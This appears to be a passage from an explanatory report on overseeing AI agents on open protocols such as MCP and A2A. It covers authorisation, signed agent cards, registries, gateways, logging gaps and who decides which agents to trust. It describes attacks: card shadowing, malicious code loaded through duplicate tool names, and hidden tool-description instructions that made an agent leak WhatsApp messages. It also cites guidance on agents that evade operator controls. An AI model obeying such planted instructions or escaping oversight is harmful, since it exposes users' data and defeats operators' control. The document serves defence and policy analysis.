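The employer may see less, because requests to the document store now come from the provider's data centre instead of Hana's laptop and so bypass a gateway on the office network. The employer can recover some control by putting a gateway in front of the store and giving the provider only that gateway's address. It can still inspect the provider's built-in tools, such as web search, only through whatever records the provider supplies. The document store and the translation company keep much the same records as before.

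Having several overseers helps less when they rely on the same records. Suppose the provider, the employer and an auditor each miss one harmful action in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one in a thousand. But if the employer and the auditor both work from the provider's log, all three will miss anything the log leaves out, and so would any additional reviewers of that log.

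### Permission to act

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification makes authorisation optional, but it requires every server to have access controls and to limit how often clients call its tools. It does not define what counts as a proper access control.

In May 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, published a security review, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which found that many MCP implementations had no authentication. The NSA examined the version before July's revision and noted that the protocol did not specify how to revoke tokens. A firm that tries to shut an agent out therefore depends on how each authorisation server handles revocation.

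An MCP extension published in June, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, lets a company's identity provider (the service that handles staff logins) grant access to the servers the company has approved (Raj, 2026, *MCP Server Authentication in 2026*). Hana's firm could approve the document store for everyone and leave out an unknown file converter. But this takes some control away from Hana, because the extension is meant to spare her the separate approvals that she might have refused.

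A2A's written rules are stricter. *A2A Protocol* quotes the specification as requiring production systems to use encrypted connections and each agent to authenticate every request according to the requirements on its card. The agent's operator writes the card, so an operator can ask for weak credentials and still follow the rule. Some deployments go further. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to the assistants on Huawei and other phones through A2A, and the Agentic AI Foundation reports that it uses dual authorisation for messages and calls that an assistant starts.

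### Signed agent cards

Hana's assistant finds the translation agent through its agent card. An attacker could copy the card and change only the web address, so the assistant would send the contract to the attacker. Security researchers call this shadowing.

The translation company can sign its card so that the assistant can detect tampering. The company puts the card's contents into a standard order and signs them with a private key. The assistant puts the card it received into the same order and checks the signature with the company's public key. If anyone has changed even one character of the address, the check fails.

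However, signing a card and checking its signature are both optional. AG2, a toolkit for building agents, signs a card only if the developer supplies a signer. Ghumare thinks checking signatures should be a developer's first security task, because an unverified card is "a URL a stranger chose for you". Even a valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular key approved the card. The firm still has to find out whether that key belongs to the translation company and whether the company is any good.

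### Registries, gateways and logs

A firm could use a registry to check who operates an agent, which version it runs and whether anyone has withdrawn its approval. A2A has no standard registry, so companies must build or buy their own lists. MCP has one, and the NSA suggests using it to list approved servers for internal use. A tool's name is not enough to identify it, because two servers can give their tools the same name. The NSA describes attackers exploiting duplicate names to make applications load malicious code.

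A gateway is a checkpoint through which a company sends its agents' traffic. The Agentic AI Foundation hosts an open one called agentgateway. A gateway can rely on the tool name in the header of a remote MCP request because the server must reject the request if the body names a different tool. Without this rule, an application could put `search` in the header and `delete` in the body. A server can also ask clients to copy certain inputs into headers. If Hana's document store did this with folder names, the firm's gateway could block requests for the contracts folder without reading the message bodies.

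Gateways miss MCP servers that run on an employee's computer, because those servers exchange messages directly with the application. Yet the NSA recommends local servers for private data, since they reduce the risk of leaks. A firm that follows this advice may have to rely on the application's logs instead. The NSA also warned that security gateways designed for MCP were still immature.

Logs are the weakest part of this oversight. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends but does not require that applications record their use of tools, and the NSA found that many recorded little or nothing. The MCP project is retiring its own logging feature and recommends OpenTelemetry, an open standard many companies already use to monitor software. The July revision also standardized the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier, a number that stays with a request as it moves between systems.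 If the assistant, the gateway and the document store all record that number, an investigator can combine their logs into one history.

The history may still end where A2A begins, because companies usually monitor each layer separately. An identifier also doesn't give anyone the right to read another company's logs, so Hana's firm would need the translation company's cooperation or a contract that requires it.

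Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* reported in spring 2026 that OpenTelemetry's format for AI systems was still experimental. The format covered model calls and tool use, but not which business policy applied to an agent. Forrester also found no mature standard for an identity that an agent could carry between suppliers' systems. There was no common format for sending all those systems an order such as "remove this agent's access to contracts", so a firm using the agent would have to revoke that access in each system separately.

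| | Required | Optional or recommended | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Tokens that work for one server, where an MCP server uses tokens; authentication in A2A | Authorisation in MCP | One order that revokes an agent's access everywhere |
| Agent cards | A declaration of how to log in | Signing and checking signatures | A mature identity standard that works across suppliers |
| Registries | – | The MCP Registry and private lists | A standard A2A registry |
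| Gateways | Readable headers on remote MCP requests | Running a gateway | A shared format for policies |
| Logs | – | Recording tool calls and trace identifiers | A stable format that includes identity and policy |

### Who decides which agents to trust

Filling these gaps could create new opportunities for capture. A2A lets anyone sign a card, but *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that whoever receives it must decide which signers to accept. If most employers accepted cards from only two certifying companies, a new translation agent would need approval from one of them to find work, even though its maker could still use A2A for free.

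Inside companies, the power to watch and stop agents may go to whichever supplier already manages staff logins. Microsoft has a registry for agents within Entra, its proprietary identity system. A firm that uses Entra for its employees has a good reason to use it for agents too, because it can then cut off access for both in one place. Forrester warns that some choices could lock companies into a single supplier's identity model. Moving the permissions of every agent might then take a firm months, even if it could replace its assistant in a day.

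On the public web, the dispute is over who gets to recognise an agent. Web Bot Auth, the signing method OpenAI asks retailers to support, lets a website check an agent's requests against a key published by the agent's maker. Any website can do this, but many leave it to Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, sells protection against bots and keeps its own list of verified bots. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers and removed it from that list. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused crawlers with an assistant fetching pages for its users.

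Website owners can overrule Cloudflare's list, but most lack the time and knowledge to judge thousands of bots themselves. If a widely used list wrongly blocks an agent, the agent could lose access to thousands of shops, instead of the one it would lose if a florist made the same mistake. Cloudflare also sits on the Agentic AI Foundation's board with several companies whose agents it has to judge. Google will have a similar dual role on Android, where it will help certify rivals to its own Gemini.

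A signature that identifies an agent's maker does not show which customer sent the agent. In comments to the standards agency NIST, industry coalitions argued that current bot detection mostly blocks automation and cannot confirm that a person has authorised an agent. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which published the comments, reports that the coalitions want standards linking each agent to the person it acts for. Such a link would help a shop with a disputed order, but could also let the shop identify people who are only browsing.

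One alternative is a decentralised identifier, a web standard that lets an agent's maker prove control of an identity without a central issuer. This would remove one gatekeeper, but a criminal can create one of these identifiers as easily as a translation company can. Somebody still has to vouch for the company behind the identifier, though several organisations could do so. Forrester describes adoption as early.

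### Whether openness makes agents less safe

Part of the security case against wide openness is that an agent's risk grows with the number of servers it connects to. Suppose each MCP server has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year and the risks are independent. If an agent connects to ten servers, the chance that at least one will be breached that year is about 10%. With fifty servers, it is about 40%. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that monthly downloads of MCP's software kits had passed 400 million, four times the figure at the start of the year. Downloads greatly overstate the number of users, but they suggest that many new connections are appearing.

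A malicious server can also make an agent misuse a trusted one. In a demonstration that the NSA describes, researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. Instructions hidden in the malicious server's tool description made the agent expose the user's WhatsApp messages. The malicious server had shown a harmless description when the user installed it, then changed the description after the second use. Many MCP applications do not ask for approval again when a server changes.

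Responsibility is also harder to assign. If the supplier's prices leak, the document store can say it received a valid token, the start-up can say Hana asked for a translation, and the translation company can say its agent did what the assistant requested. In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) find that A2A's opacity makes it harder to verify an agent's work and decide who is liable. Most of them work for Microsoft, which sells agent software, but they want better audit trails rather than fewer suppliers.

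Evidence that openness itself causes these failures is limited. The NSA gives no rate of successful attacks, and some of its cases would be the same in a closed system. For example, one MCP server received access to all of a user's code on GitHub, so a malicious tool could copy private code into a public project. A proprietary connector with the same permission would have the same flaw. Neglected software is a problem more specific to open systems, because anyone can publish a server and then stop maintaining it. Guo and colleagues' count of inactive servers suggests this is common.

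Defenders of openness reply that relying on one overseer creates a single point of failure. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file in Cloudflare's bot-detection system disrupted much of its network for about three hours, and people could not reach ChatGPT, X and many other services. A company that hosted most agents and all their safeguards could cause similar disruption. It could also hide its mistakes more easily, whereas anyone can inspect MCP's specification and much of the software built on it. Outside researchers found a serious flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers, and its developers fixed it.

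Nobody seems to have compared how often agents go wrong on open protocols with how often they do in one company's closed system. Breaches are likely to be more frequent where there are many small suppliers, while a failure at a dominant supplier would affect more people at once. Narrow permissions reduce both risks. If Hana's assistant can read only the folder she is working in, neither a malicious server nor a mistake by the provider can expose her other folders through that permission.

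### What public bodies are doing

In February 2026 NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. In a separate paper, NIST asked how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that can enter their systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST has since published articles on the subject by Fisher (2026), who argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026), who proposed *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

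In August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that federal agencies, too, had no unified system for identifying their own AI agents (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

In October, NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten practices for handling incidents in which an advanced agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take and gets around its operator's controls. It recommends monitoring agents, testing the monitors, keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. An operator that followed this advice would give outsiders some of the information that A2A does not expose. But the practices are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, though they may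 also apply to companies that deploy agents.

The NSA joined Australia's cybersecurity agency and others in issuing similar guidance on agents in April, according to the NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026). None of these documents gives Hana's firm a right to see the translation company's logs.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and the Internet Engineering Task Force are both working on standards for AI and the web. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less duplication between them than one might expect. A W3C community group hopes to produce standards for communication between agents by 2027. NIST has no vote in the Agentic AI Foundation, but it can give the foundation technical advice, and it could recommend a standard that the foundation's largest members had not chosen.
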